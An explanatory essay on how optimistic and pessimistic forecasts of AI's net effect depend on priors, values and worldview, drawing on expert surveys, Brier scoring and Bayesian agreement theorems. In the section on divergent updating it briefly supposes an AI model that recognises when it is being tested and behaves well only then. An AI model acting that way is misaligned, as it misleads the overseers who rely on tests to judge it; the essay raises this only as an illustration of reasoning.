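# Optimism and Pessimism about AI: How Far Forecasts of Its Net Effect Rest on Prior Worldview, and Whether They Can Be Checked

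## What forecasts of AI's net effect say, and why they are hard to check

A forecast of AI's net effect is a judgment about whether AI will do people more good than harm over a stated period, compared with a world without it. Scientists, company heads, professional forecasters and ordinary survey respondents all make such forecasts, and they disagree a great deal, even when they have read much the same material. They may disagree about the evidence on AI, or they may have brought different expectations and values to it. It is harder to tell which because most of the outcomes they forecast are still far off.

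In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict things, asked about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) reports that 57.5% of AI experts, 42.0% of the public and 69.8% of superforecasters expected a somewhat or very positive impact. Superforecasters are people with high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

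Other surveys found different results. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the same country and the same 20 years, found that 56% of experts but only 17% of the public expected a positive impact. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found more pessimism, with 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners taking a negative view of AI's future impact on society. The results probably differ partly because the surveys polled different people and offered different answer choices. For instance, a third of Pew's public respondents picked "equally positive and negative".

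FRI's figures come from Wave 8 of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it began in June 2025 and surveys about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Over the first three waves, the panel had 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public. FRI sought experts whom a policymaker might plausibly consult, such as top-cited authors and staff at leading AI companies. It pays experts $2,000 for a full year, with prizes for accuracy and for good written reasoning. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, while Pew's regular panel aims for 10 to 15 minutes.

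The experts who responded differed somewhat from those FRI had invited. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement about doing the most good in which worry about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 14% of invitees. Staff of top AI labs were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the experts to correct for both differences and found that their results barely changed. This is reassuring, but the survey waves they checked included no question on whether AI's impact would be good or bad. The public group consists largely of especially engaged participants from FRI's earlier studies. Reweighting by age, income or party makes the group match the country on those traits, but its members are still more engaged than the people a normal poll reaches.

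### Size and sign

People often confuse how much AI will matter with whether it will be good. FRI measures the first with the Technological Richter Scale, which comes from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*. The blogger thezvi quotes Silver's definitions in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. The scale is logarithmic, like the one for earthquakes, so each level is roughly ten times the one below. Credit cards are low in level 7, and electricity and the car are at level 8. Level 9 includes fire, the printing press and nuclear weapons, so a technology can score high whether it is beneficial or harmful. Level 10 is a new epoch for the planet, and one of Silver's examples is AI replacing humans in their dominant position.

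LEAP panelists gave a probability for each level of "net impact" that AI might reach by the end of 2040. The levels run from small to large and don't distinguish good effects from bad ones. FRI also told respondents that it would never resolve the question, because the answer is inherently subjective.

| Group | Mean level, Wave 1 (summer 2025) | Mean level, Wave 8 (spring 2026) | Expect a positive US impact (Wave 8) |
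|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | 57.5% |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | 69.8% |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | 42.0% |

The expert and superforecaster figures cover the 264 people who answered in both waves. All three averages rose, though 11% of individuals lowered their forecast by more than a full level, while 15% raised theirs by as much. Superforecasters expect a slightly smaller effect than experts do, and more of them expect a good one. The public expects the smallest effect and is the least hopeful. You can't infer whether a group expects AI's effect to be good or bad from how large it expects the effect to be.

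For one person, though, the two answers can be closely linked. Thezvi agrees with Silver that a level 10 would be either very good or very bad, with little in between. Silver put the odds at even, and thezvi thinks they are worse. At level 7, by contrast, thezvi is at least 90% confident of a substantially good result. Two people who shared this view would still split into an optimist and a pessimist if one expected AI to stall at level 8 and the other expected it to reach 10. Thezvi also complains that most arguments for a good outcome are really arguments that AI will never reach level 10. Thezvi is worried about AI, and people who expect a good level 10 would dispute this. Expert forecasts are spread widely enough to allow such a split, with 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10.

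### What a scored forecast looks like

Forecasters usually check themselves with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives an example. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year at 5%. (These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize.) AI solved one, so the forecast scored (0.05 − 1)², or 0.9025, where the worst possible score is 1. Had AI failed, the same forecast would have scored 0.0025. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes a newer version, the Brier Index, which puts the same information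 on a scale from 0 to 100%, where always answering 50% scores 50%.

The Brier score, where lower is better, gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

One result proves little. If 5% was the right probability, the event would still happen one time in twenty, so a fair test needs many questions. Their wording must also be strict enough that nobody can dispute the answer afterwards, but this can mean that a forecaster who predicted something very similar gets no credit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a near miss. FRI had asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, just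 after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because the models had already been released.

### Why net effect resists scoring

A forecast of AI's net effect is harder to check than the mathematics forecast in almost every respect, first because people have not agreed on what to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports Wave 10 of its panel, held in June and July 2026, which forecast AI's possible benefits if progress up to 2030 is slow or rapid. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Forecast US life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. With rapid progress, advanced economies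 were forecast to grow 5% a year in 2050, against about 2% over the past two decades. The panel also forecast life satisfaction, which Gallup measures by asking people worldwide to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. The average was 5.44 in 2025. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6, however fast AI progresses, and none was above 6.1.

Someone who counts lives would call that a large benefit, while someone who counts reported satisfaction would see almost none. There is a decent case that the ladder is too insensitive to show the benefit, since scores hardly moved through the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic, and an average over the living has no obvious place for a death that didn't happen. But some of the forecasters did expect satisfaction to stay flat, because they thought the new wealth would stay in few hands or people would lose their sense of purpose.

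A dollar value doesn't capture AI's net effect either. The median expert thought US chatbot users would want about $450 on average to give up AI for a month in 2026, but a minority of heavy users drives that average, and it leaves out people who are harmed by AI but never use it. When researchers split the question into parts, experts expect benefits in some areas and harm in others. In FRI's Wave 8, 72.7% of experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems, and 68.4% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Pew Research Center found that 84% of experts were positive about AI's effect on medical care, while 61% expected it to harm elections. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review of the research literature, found mostly positive expectations for income and health and mostly negative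 ones for inequality, social cohesion and existential risk. No one has a common measure for weighing gains in health against harm to elections.

Even with an agreed measure, there is no world without AI to compare ours with. In Murphy and colleagues, the median expert expected US white-collar employment to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, against 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Official statistics will show whether the 2% forecast was right, but not how much of any shortfall from the trend was due to AI rather than a recession or something else. Murphy and colleagues note that they did not ask for AI's causal effect. The benefits wave also lacks a comparison without AI, because it compares slow AI with rapid AI.

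Astral Codex Ten describes how FRI researchers are trying to study causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which a player builds a civilisation. They can load a saved game, change one thing, and play on from there as often as they like. This may show whether a forecaster is good at causal questions in general, but it can't show how real history would have gone if one thing had been different.

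A 20-year forecast made in 2026 can't be checked until 2046, long after the people who wanted to use it have made their decisions. The evidence for forecasting skill comes mostly from much shorter spans. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is an impressive advantage, but 20 years is about 24 times as long as 300 days, and finding out whether the advantage lasts that long would also take years. By July 2026, AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on one evolving set of questions, but their 20-year forecasts would take just as long to check.

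Some outcomes would leave nobody to score the forecasts. In Wave 9, FRI asked about catastrophes in which more than 10% of people die within five years, and survivors could in principle check those forecasts. Forecasts of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, are harder to score. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of extinction is 5%. Anyone who scores the forecast will be living in a world where extinction didn't happen, and in that world a forecast of *q* receives a penalty of *q*². The forecaster therefore gets the best score by reporting zero, even though the same rule rewards honest forecasts when either outcome can be scored.

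### Agreeing on every probability

Suppose all of that went away, and two people agreed completely about what might happen. They could still disagree about whether AI is good on balance. Say both of them give a 95% chance to a good outcome and a 5% chance to a catastrophe, and both value the good outcome at +10. One of them puts the catastrophe at −100. That person's expected net effect is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 9.5 − 5 = +4.5.

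The other thinks the catastrophe is far worse, perhaps because it would also wipe out everyone who might have lived later, and puts it at −1,000:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = 9.5 − 50 = −40.5.

Suppose two people both give AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 95% chance of bringing a benefit, but only one of them gives the catastrophe more than 19 times as much weight as the benefit. That person will expect AI's net effect to be negative, while the other will expect it to be positive. A survey would record one pessimist and one optimist, but their Brier scores would always be identical because their probabilities are the same. Facts about AI can't determine which weighting is right.

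Evidence can still change either person's verdict, but at different probabilities. The person who uses −100 becomes a pessimist only if the chance of catastrophe rises above about 9%, while the person who uses −1,000 considers AI worth it only if that chance falls below about 1%. A study that lowered everyone's estimate from 5% to 3% would change neither verdict.

The Richter figures have a similar problem. If each level on Silver's scale is ten times the last, the 11% probability that experts give to level 10 accounts for about four-fifths of the total size of the effect they expect from AI. The exact fraction means little, because the scale is only roughly logarithmic and wasn't designed for this kind of calculation. Whether the whole forecast is good or bad therefore depends mostly on how a person divides that 11% between good and bad outcomes, and past experience is least useful for judging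 that.

### What people bring to the question

Outlook, meaning whatever a person brings to the question before looking at AI, covers three different things. A disposition is a lasting tendency to expect good or bad outcomes in general. If disposition is behind someone's view of AI, the same optimism or pessimism should show up in their forecasts about unrelated subjects. A worldview is a set of broad beliefs about how the world works, such as how fast societies change or how far to trust a long chain of argument. One LEAP expert wrote that radical change in major systems takes longer than four or five years, a claim that would also apply to nuclear power or school reform. Values are what a person counts as good or bad, and how heavily, as with the −100 and the −1,000.

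Surveys often fail to separate disposition, worldview and values. *Conditional Values* (2026) found that, across 24 countries, the strongest predictor of judging AI good for humanity was general optimism about science and technology. Such optimism could reflect a sunny temperament or a considered reading of the last two centuries. Disposition and worldview affect the probabilities people assign, so a long enough run of scored forecasts could in principle expose a bad one. Values affect how people judge the outcomes once the probabilities are set, which scoring doesn't test.

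Worldview affects forecasts largely through the prior, the probability a person gives a claim before considering a particular body of evidence. A common way to get a prior is to pick a reference class, a set of past cases that supplies a starting rate. Someone who groups AI with electricity and the car starts from cases that most people are glad of, while someone who groups it with the arrival of a more capable species starts from the rise of humans, which is Silver's level 10 and harmed many other animals. Both classes are defensible, but they give very different starting points.

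Evidence should then move the prior by Bayes' rule, but people can also disagree about what the evidence is. In the reasoning that Murphy and colleagues collected, one expert saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another described the progress over much the same period as immense and thought highly autonomous systems could follow. The two may have started from different priors or seen different things in the same few years, and their written answers don't show which.

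## Theory: when shared evidence should outweigh a prior

Bayes' rule separates what a person believed beforehand from what a piece of evidence adds. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. As Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, set it out, the rule is then a single multiplication:

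odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises a person's confidence in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose Ana gives a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe and Ben gives 0.12%. These figures come from a structured debate between worried and unworried forecasters. Ana's odds are 0.25 and Ben's are about 0.0012, so hers are 208 times his. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Ana's odds rise to 2.5, a probability of about 71%. Ben's rise to 0.012, or about 1.2%.

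Ana and Ben started 20 percentage points apart and are now 70 points apart. Ben gave the evidence exactly the same weight as Ana did, although the wider gap might suggest he dismissed it, and her odds are still 208 times his. Reassuring evidence with a ratio of 1/10 would have taken Ana to 2.4% and Ben to 0.012%. Their estimates would then be only about 2.4 points apart, but the ratio between their odds would be the same.

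| Likelihood ratio of the shared evidence | Ana | Ben | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.4% | 0.012% | 2.4 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| 10 | 71.4% | 1.2% | 70.2 |
| 58 | 93.5% | 6.5% | 87.0 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 54.6% | 45.0 |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 92.3% | 7.6 |

The gap is widest at a ratio of about 58 and then narrows. Ben needs evidence with a ratio of 832 before he thinks a catastrophe is as likely as not. Three independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 10 each would be more than enough. If each piece has a ratio of only 1.1, he needs 71 of them. These must also be independent, so ten articles about one test result count as one piece of evidence.

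### One probability, many histories

A survey normally records only a person's final estimate. Ana's 20% could be a prior of 20% that the evidence left unchanged, a prior of 2.4% combined with a likelihood ratio of 10, or a prior of 71% combined with a likelihood ratio of 1/10. Any prior strictly between 0 and 1 can lead to 20%, given a suitable likelihood ratio. So an optimist alarmed by the evidence and a pessimist reassured by it can give the same answer.

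This is an identification problem, because the data fit more than one explanation and collecting more of the same sort won't help. The same problem arises when two people disagree. The factor of 208 between Ana's and Ben's posterior odds is the ratio of their prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their likelihood ratios. It could all come from their priors, or all from how they read the evidence, or a factor of about 14 could come from each.

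To tell these apart, researchers have to ask for more than one number. They can ask for the likelihood ratio directly, which is how many times more likely someone thinks the evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming than if it weren't. Many people will find that question odd, and a conditional forecast is a more natural way to get the same information. Say Ana would go to 40% if some event happened by 2030 and to 10% if it didn't. Dividing the odds for each answer by her current odds gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 for the event and about 0.44 for its absence. If Ben's answers imply the same ratios, the two agree on what the event would mean, and their disagreement comes from something else.

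Researchers can also ask people for a forecast, show them some evidence, and ask again. Dividing the odds afterwards by the odds before gives the likelihood ratio each person actually used, provided nothing else changed their answer, such as a wish to please the researcher. The survey must accept fractions of a percent, because a form that takes only whole percentages would record Ben's tenfold increase as a move from 0% to 1%.

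None of these methods recovers what Ana would have thought before she knew anything about AI, because she can't unlearn what she knows. In practice, the prior that researchers measure is the belief a person brought to the study, which already reflects years of reading.

### When opinions must converge

Priors should stop mattering once there is enough good evidence. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage argued that a Bayesian who gives the truth any probability above zero will eventually learn it, as long as the evidence is informative. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz point out in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (2016) that two people who see the same evidence should then end up agreeing, however far apart they began.

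David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result in 1962. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates it with two people who watch the same coin and start with different beliefs about its bias. As they see more tosses, both learn the bias. Their probabilities for every event that concerns future tosses, such as heads coming up on more than half of them, also converge, even for the event on which they differ most.

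Blackwell and Dubins assumed that the two people agree about which events have a probability of zero. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that this assumption is essentially necessary. Ana and Ben meet it for catastrophe, because neither puts the chance at zero. Evidence could never change the estimate of someone who did, since zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero.

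The theorem is weaker than it sounds, partly because it sets no limit on how long agreement takes. Another reason is that, on a Bayesian reading, it shows only that one forecaster *believes* the two sets of forecasts will converge, as *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) notes. Ana could be certain that she and Ben will eventually agree and still be wrong, if the world turns out to be one her prior ruled out.

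The economist Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem requires a common prior but not a long run of evidence. If two people share a prior and each one's current probability for an event is common knowledge (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on), their probabilities must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence. *Aumann’s Agreement Revisited* gives Aumann's own illustration. Two people think every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. The one who saw heads gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and the one who saw tails gives it 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

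They move because each trusts the other to have reasoned correctly. Suppose Ben thinks people would certainly raise the alarm if a catastrophe were coming, but would have a 5% chance of raising it through faulty reasoning if one weren't. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.05, or 20, which raises his probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to at most 2.3%. Even if Ana has superb reasons, hearing only that she is alarmed can't move him further.

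Ana and Ben know each other's forecasts and still disagree. If both are reasoning consistently, Aumann's theorem implies that they have different priors, or that their forecasts aren't common knowledge, perhaps because one doubts that the other's is honest or well reasoned. The theorem doesn't show which of these explains their disagreement.

### When reasonable people can stay apart

Savage assumed that people know how the evidence relates to the truth. Acemoglu and his co-authors drop that assumption. In one of their examples, a department chair tells the university president that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A promotion candidate with three papers there looks strong, and one with five looks stronger. But if a candidate had 2,000, the president would start to doubt the chair's claim. Similarly, an AI model that passes a few hard safety tests is reassuring, but one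 that passes every test anyone can think of may make people wonder what the tests measure.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that even slight doubt of this sort can keep people from ever agreeing. In a version of their main example with numbers filled in, the world is in state A or state B, and a series of signals arrives, each "a" or "b". Chloe starts with a probability of 1/3 for state A, and Dev starts with 2/3. Chloe is 99% sure that the signal matching the true state turns up between 69.5% and 70.5% of the time. Dev is 99% sure that it turns up between 71.5% and 72.5% of the time. Each leaves a 1% chance that the signals carry no information, in which case any frequency is equally likely.

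Over a very long run, "a" turns up 70% of the time. Chloe considers that frequency about 9,900 times as likely in state A as in state B, so she becomes almost certain of A. Dev, who expected a different range of frequencies, concludes that the signals were uninformative and keeps his prior probability of 2/3 for A. If the frequency had been 72%, Dev would have become almost certain of A and Chloe would have kept her prior of 1/3. If neither had expected the frequency, both would have kept their priors. In every case, they end up at least about a third apart. Before seeing any signals, each is nearly sure that they will learn the truth and that the other will not.

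After enough signals, Chloe and Dev both forecast that "a" will keep turning up 70% of the time, but they disagree about what that frequency means. Similarly, two forecasters could come to agree on next year's AI test scores and job figures, and predict both equally well, while disagreeing as much as before about whether AI will be good for people.

This result depends largely on the sharp edges of the two ranges in the example. More generally, Acemoglu and colleagues find that tiny doubts about the evidence can produce large permanent disagreements when the probability people give to results far from what they expected tails off slowly, but not when it falls as fast as in a bell curve. Beliefs can also come very close together and stay there for a long time before they diverge. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* treats failure to converge as the normal case and calls for substantive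 restrictions on what people are assumed to believe, ideally based on experiments.

People can even move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. Psychologists who have observed this in the laboratory have usually attributed it to bias, but Jern and his co-authors show that it can follow from Bayes' rule. They imagine two doctors who disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. A test shows high cholesterol. Both doctors know this result is most probable with disease 1 and low blood sugar, or with disease 2 and high blood sugar, but they disagree about how likely the patient is to have low blood sugar.

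Suppose high cholesterol has a 90% chance in those two combinations and a 10% chance in the others. The first doctor gives disease 1 a 60% chance and low blood sugar an 80% chance. For that doctor, the test result has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 under disease 1 and 0.26 under disease 2. The likelihood ratio is about 2.8, so belief in disease 1 rises to 81%. The other doctor gives disease 1 a 40% chance and low blood sugar a 20% chance. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 0.35, and belief in disease 1 falls to 19%. Neither doctor made a mistake, and they agreed about how the test works.

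Jern and colleagues also prove that two people must move in the same direction if they agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis and no background factor affects the evidence except through the hypothesis. So when two forecasters move apart after reading the same AI study, it makes sense to look for a background factor like the blood sugar. If one thinks a model can tell when it is being tested and the other doesn't, its good behaviour in a test could reassure one and worry the other. They could then argue about whether models recognise tests, which researchers can investigate.

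### A question that gets answered once

AI's long-run net effect fails most of the conditions for convergence. Advanced AI will arrive only once, so forecasters can't observe repeated trials as they could with a coin. New data on test scores, accidents and wages appear all the time, but there are no past cases to show how such data relate to the eventual outcome. Forecasters therefore face large uncertainty about what the evidence means, and Acemoglu and colleagues showed that even slight uncertainty of this kind can prevent convergence.

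The source of the evidence also keeps changing. Their model treats the signals as repeated draws from one fixed process, which poorly describes AI systems that developers replace every few months. They mention work by the economist Mordecai Kurz in which people agree about long-run frequencies but still fail to converge because the world keeps changing. Time is also limited. If Ben gets three independent pieces of weak evidence a year, each with a ratio of 1.1, he'll need more than 23 years to reach even odds, which is too late for a 20-year forecast.

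The theorems' conditions hold much better for narrow, recurring questions, such as how a new model will score on a test, and people with different priors should converge quite fast on those. Some observations could also be so much more probable under one view than another that they would outweigh a factor of 208, but the theorems don't guarantee that such an observation will turn up in time.

### Expecting to change your mind

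Bayes' rule also limits what people can consistently expect of their own future beliefs. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, illustrates this with a coin that is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time. If you think the two equally likely, you expect heads with a probability of 60%. Your belief that the coin is fair will drop to 41.7% after heads and rise to 62.5% after tails. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these average 0.6 × 41.7% + 0.4 × 62.5% = 50%, the same as your current belief. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. It implies that anyone who expects, on average, to become more worried should already be more worried.

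The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the idea to AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. After trying a new model such as GPT-4, many people who hadn't worried about existential risk from AI become much more worried. Carlsmith grants that this makes sense if the model surprised them, or if they learned something else they hadn't expected, such as experts quitting their jobs. It makes less sense for someone who already expected AI to get much better, because that person could have predicted becoming more worried.

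The martingale property can be used to quantify Carlsmith's point. If Ben is consistent at 0.12%, he can give at most a 0.24% chance to ever reaching 50%, because 0.24% × 50% = 0.12%. He can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1.2%. If he suspects that he would be at 5% after seeing an AI run a company, and thinks there is a one in four chance he'll see that, he should already be at 1.25% or more. Asking Ben how likely he is to see such evidence, and where he would be afterward, is a good way to find out whether he believes his number.

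Pessimists face the same test. Suppose Ana's 20% consists of a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years and 10% in the ten after that. She will probably become calmer, because there is a 90% chance that the first ten years will pass safely and her estimate will fall to 10/90, or about 11%. This is consistent because there is also a 10% chance that her estimate will rise to 100%, which keeps the average at 20%. But if each new model frightens Ana on release and stops frightening her a few months later, and she expects the next one to do the same, she should discount the fright in advance.

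Dorst thinks such predictable changes are common. Someone about to form their first political views doesn't know which side they'll join, but knows that opinions on abortion and guns tend to go together. They can therefore predict that they will grow more confident that one side is right about both. A person about to join an AI safety group or an AI company may be able to make a similar prediction. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* argues that predictable shifts can still be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the rational response to it isn't obvious. Much of the evidence about AI's long-run effects is probably like that. So a predictable shift is a reason to look for a mistake, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

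### Where a prior came from

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should be able to explain how they came to have their priors, and that the explanation should make it reasonable to rely on them. If Ana and Ben have shared everything they know and still disagree, then by his argument they can't justify the disagreement just by saying that they have different priors.

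Hanson imagines a gene for optimism or pessimism. You and your sister each had an equal and independent chance of inheriting your mother's optimism or your father's pessimism. If you inherited the optimism and she inherited the pessimism, you know that this had nothing to do with how well things will go. It would be strange to expect a better future than she does because of it.

The formal version adds what Hanson calls a pre-prior, the belief a person would have about events, and about which priors people will end up with, before learning which prior is theirs. Hanson requires that a person's actual prior be what they would get by updating the pre-prior on who received which prior. So if you think an event would be just as likely had you and someone else swapped priors, you must both give it the same prior probability. If two astronomers disagree about the size of the universe because of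 their priors, each has to believe that their own prior is correlated with the size of the universe and that the other's isn't, except to the extent that it is correlated with their own. Ordinary genetics gives neither of them any reason to believe that.

This argument doesn't apply to disagreements that come from different information. If Ben has spent ten years studying how slowly companies adopt new technology, he knows things that Ana doesn't, so he can defend disagreeing with her.

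*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls the argument "not clearly right", though worth careful thought. One difficulty is that the pre-prior describes a state nobody was ever in. Another is that justification has to stop somewhere, and a person who gave up every belief with an accidental origin might have no beliefs left with which to judge those origins. Even if Hanson is right, the argument establishes only that Ana and Ben should share a prior, not what that prior should be. Two compromises that both look fair differ by a factor of six. Averaging their probabilities gives about 10%, while averaging their odds on a logarithmic scale, which treats a factor of ten as the same distance anywhere, gives 1.7%.

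### "You only believe that because of your temperament"

Critics say that people who fear AI are gloomy by nature, or that people who welcome it are naive. Philosophers discuss such charges as a problem of irrelevant influences. Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) defines an irrelevant influence as something that affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

Some causes of a belief are also reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that the baby's name is Owen. Similarly, someone who is told "You only worry because you've spent ten years building these systems" probably gained evidence from that work. An anxious temperament can also cause worry about AI, but it has no bearing on what AI will do.

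Almost every belief has some irrelevant influence behind it, so the mere presence of one can't be enough reason to abandon a belief. Vavova describes an experiment in which people watch a video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill patients. Afterwards they learn that hidden cues in the video primed half of them to misread the data. A participant who finds the data convincing now has a 50% chance of having misread it, and should lose confidence. The participant can't justify staying confident by answering, "Pet therapy does work, and I believe it does, so I was lucky." The experimenter might also have been primed in the past, but has no evidence of it and so no need to worry.

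Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or the arguments for it. Vavova rejects the stricter rule that people should revise whenever they *lack* independent reason to think they are reliable, because nobody can set aside all their beliefs and still show that their thinking is reliable, so the rule would lead to doubt about everything.

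The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard in 1961. He was later troubled to notice that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a distinction in the philosophy of language that Harvard graduates tended to reject, though both groups knew the same arguments. Vavova argues that because Cohen thought the schools equally good, he had reason to suspect that his own view was mistaken. He could have kept it if he had known that Harvard students were more in awe of their professors. A forecaster who would have held the opposite view of AI after joining a different company or discussion group is in much the same position. It matters whether they have some reason, apart from the group's conclusions about AI, to think that their group is better at finding the truth.

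White suspects that disagreement is the real reason for doubt in such cases, and that Cohen should worry because clever people at Harvard think otherwise. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everyone in a country, they would have reason to distrust their beliefs even if nobody disagreed with them.

To apply this to temperament and AI, a critic has to show both that temperament affected Ana's forecast and that it moved the forecast away from what the evidence supports. Evidence that optimistic people expect more good from AI supports only the first claim. We can't tell from it whether the optimists are too hopeful, the pessimists too gloomy, or both. A critic who uses it against Ana alone has to explain why Ben's optimistic temperament doesn't count against him.

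The size of temperament's effect matters too. Suppose Ana learns that there is a 50% chance that anxiety multiplied her odds by four. Without that effect her probability would be about 6%, so averaging the two possibilities lowers it from 20% to about 13%. If Ben learns that there is a 50% chance that cheerfulness divided his odds by four, he should go from 0.12% to about 0.3%. After both adjustments, Ana's odds are still about 50 times Ben's. To explain the whole disagreement, temperament would have to account for the original 208-fold difference in their odds.

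Concluding from this that Ana is wrong would be a genetic fallacy, meaning an inference from where a belief came from to whether it is true. If her 20% rested entirely on anxiety, that would remove her support for 20% without adding any for 0.12%. The same applies in reverse to Ben. Often people know that something has influenced them but not how much, or even in which direction. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses such "gray cases", in which learning about an influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that it does give a person reason to do something about the worry. For example, a forecaster might check whether their past forecasts on unrelated subjects were too gloomy.

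Such a check works better for a disposition than for a worldview. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that machine learning researchers disagree about AI risk mainly because they differ over how far abstract arguments can establish strong conclusions without directly relevant data. A person's view on that shapes how they judge nearly everything else, including any evidence about whether the view is sound. Vavova considers a similar case, in which everything Cohen believes rests on the disputed distinction, and concludes that he would then have no independent grounds for thinking he is mistaken, and so no obligation to revise his beliefs. Some philosophers also hold that two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they weigh it by different standards. Even then, as Vavova notes, a person can break their own standards.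 Someone who distrusts long chains of argument that end in disaster, but accepts equally long ones that end in abundance, is being inconsistent whichever standard is right.

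## Surveys: does a general outlook predict views of AI?

A general outlook should affect how people see many unrelated dangers, not only AI. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, looked for this pattern among 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. Nearly a third expected the world to end within their lifetime.

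Billet told the German broadcaster DW, in *American apocalypse* (2026), that when people talk about the end of the world, some mean human extinction, while others mean a collapse of civilisation that might lead to a utopia. Billet's team therefore ran six pilot studies, with 2,079 people in the US and Canada, to develop a questionnaire with five dimensions: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

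According to Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, each participant then read about one randomly assigned kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological risks included unregulated AI. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget.

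UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that people who thought the end of the world was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. People who expected a divine cause were less willing to support such action. Those who felt some personal control over the end were more willing to accept dramatic government interventions. People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action, which puzzled the researchers. The beliefs still predicted people's responses after the team controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiracy thinking and religious fundamentalism.

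This is the best survey evidence that a general outlook affects how people see AI, because the same beliefs also predict reactions to debt crises and pandemics. But each person judged only one kind of risk, so we can't compare anyone's view of AI with their view of pandemics. Only about 280 people judged technology. The links may also be weak, since in a sample of 1,409 a correlation of just over 0.05 is statistically significant.

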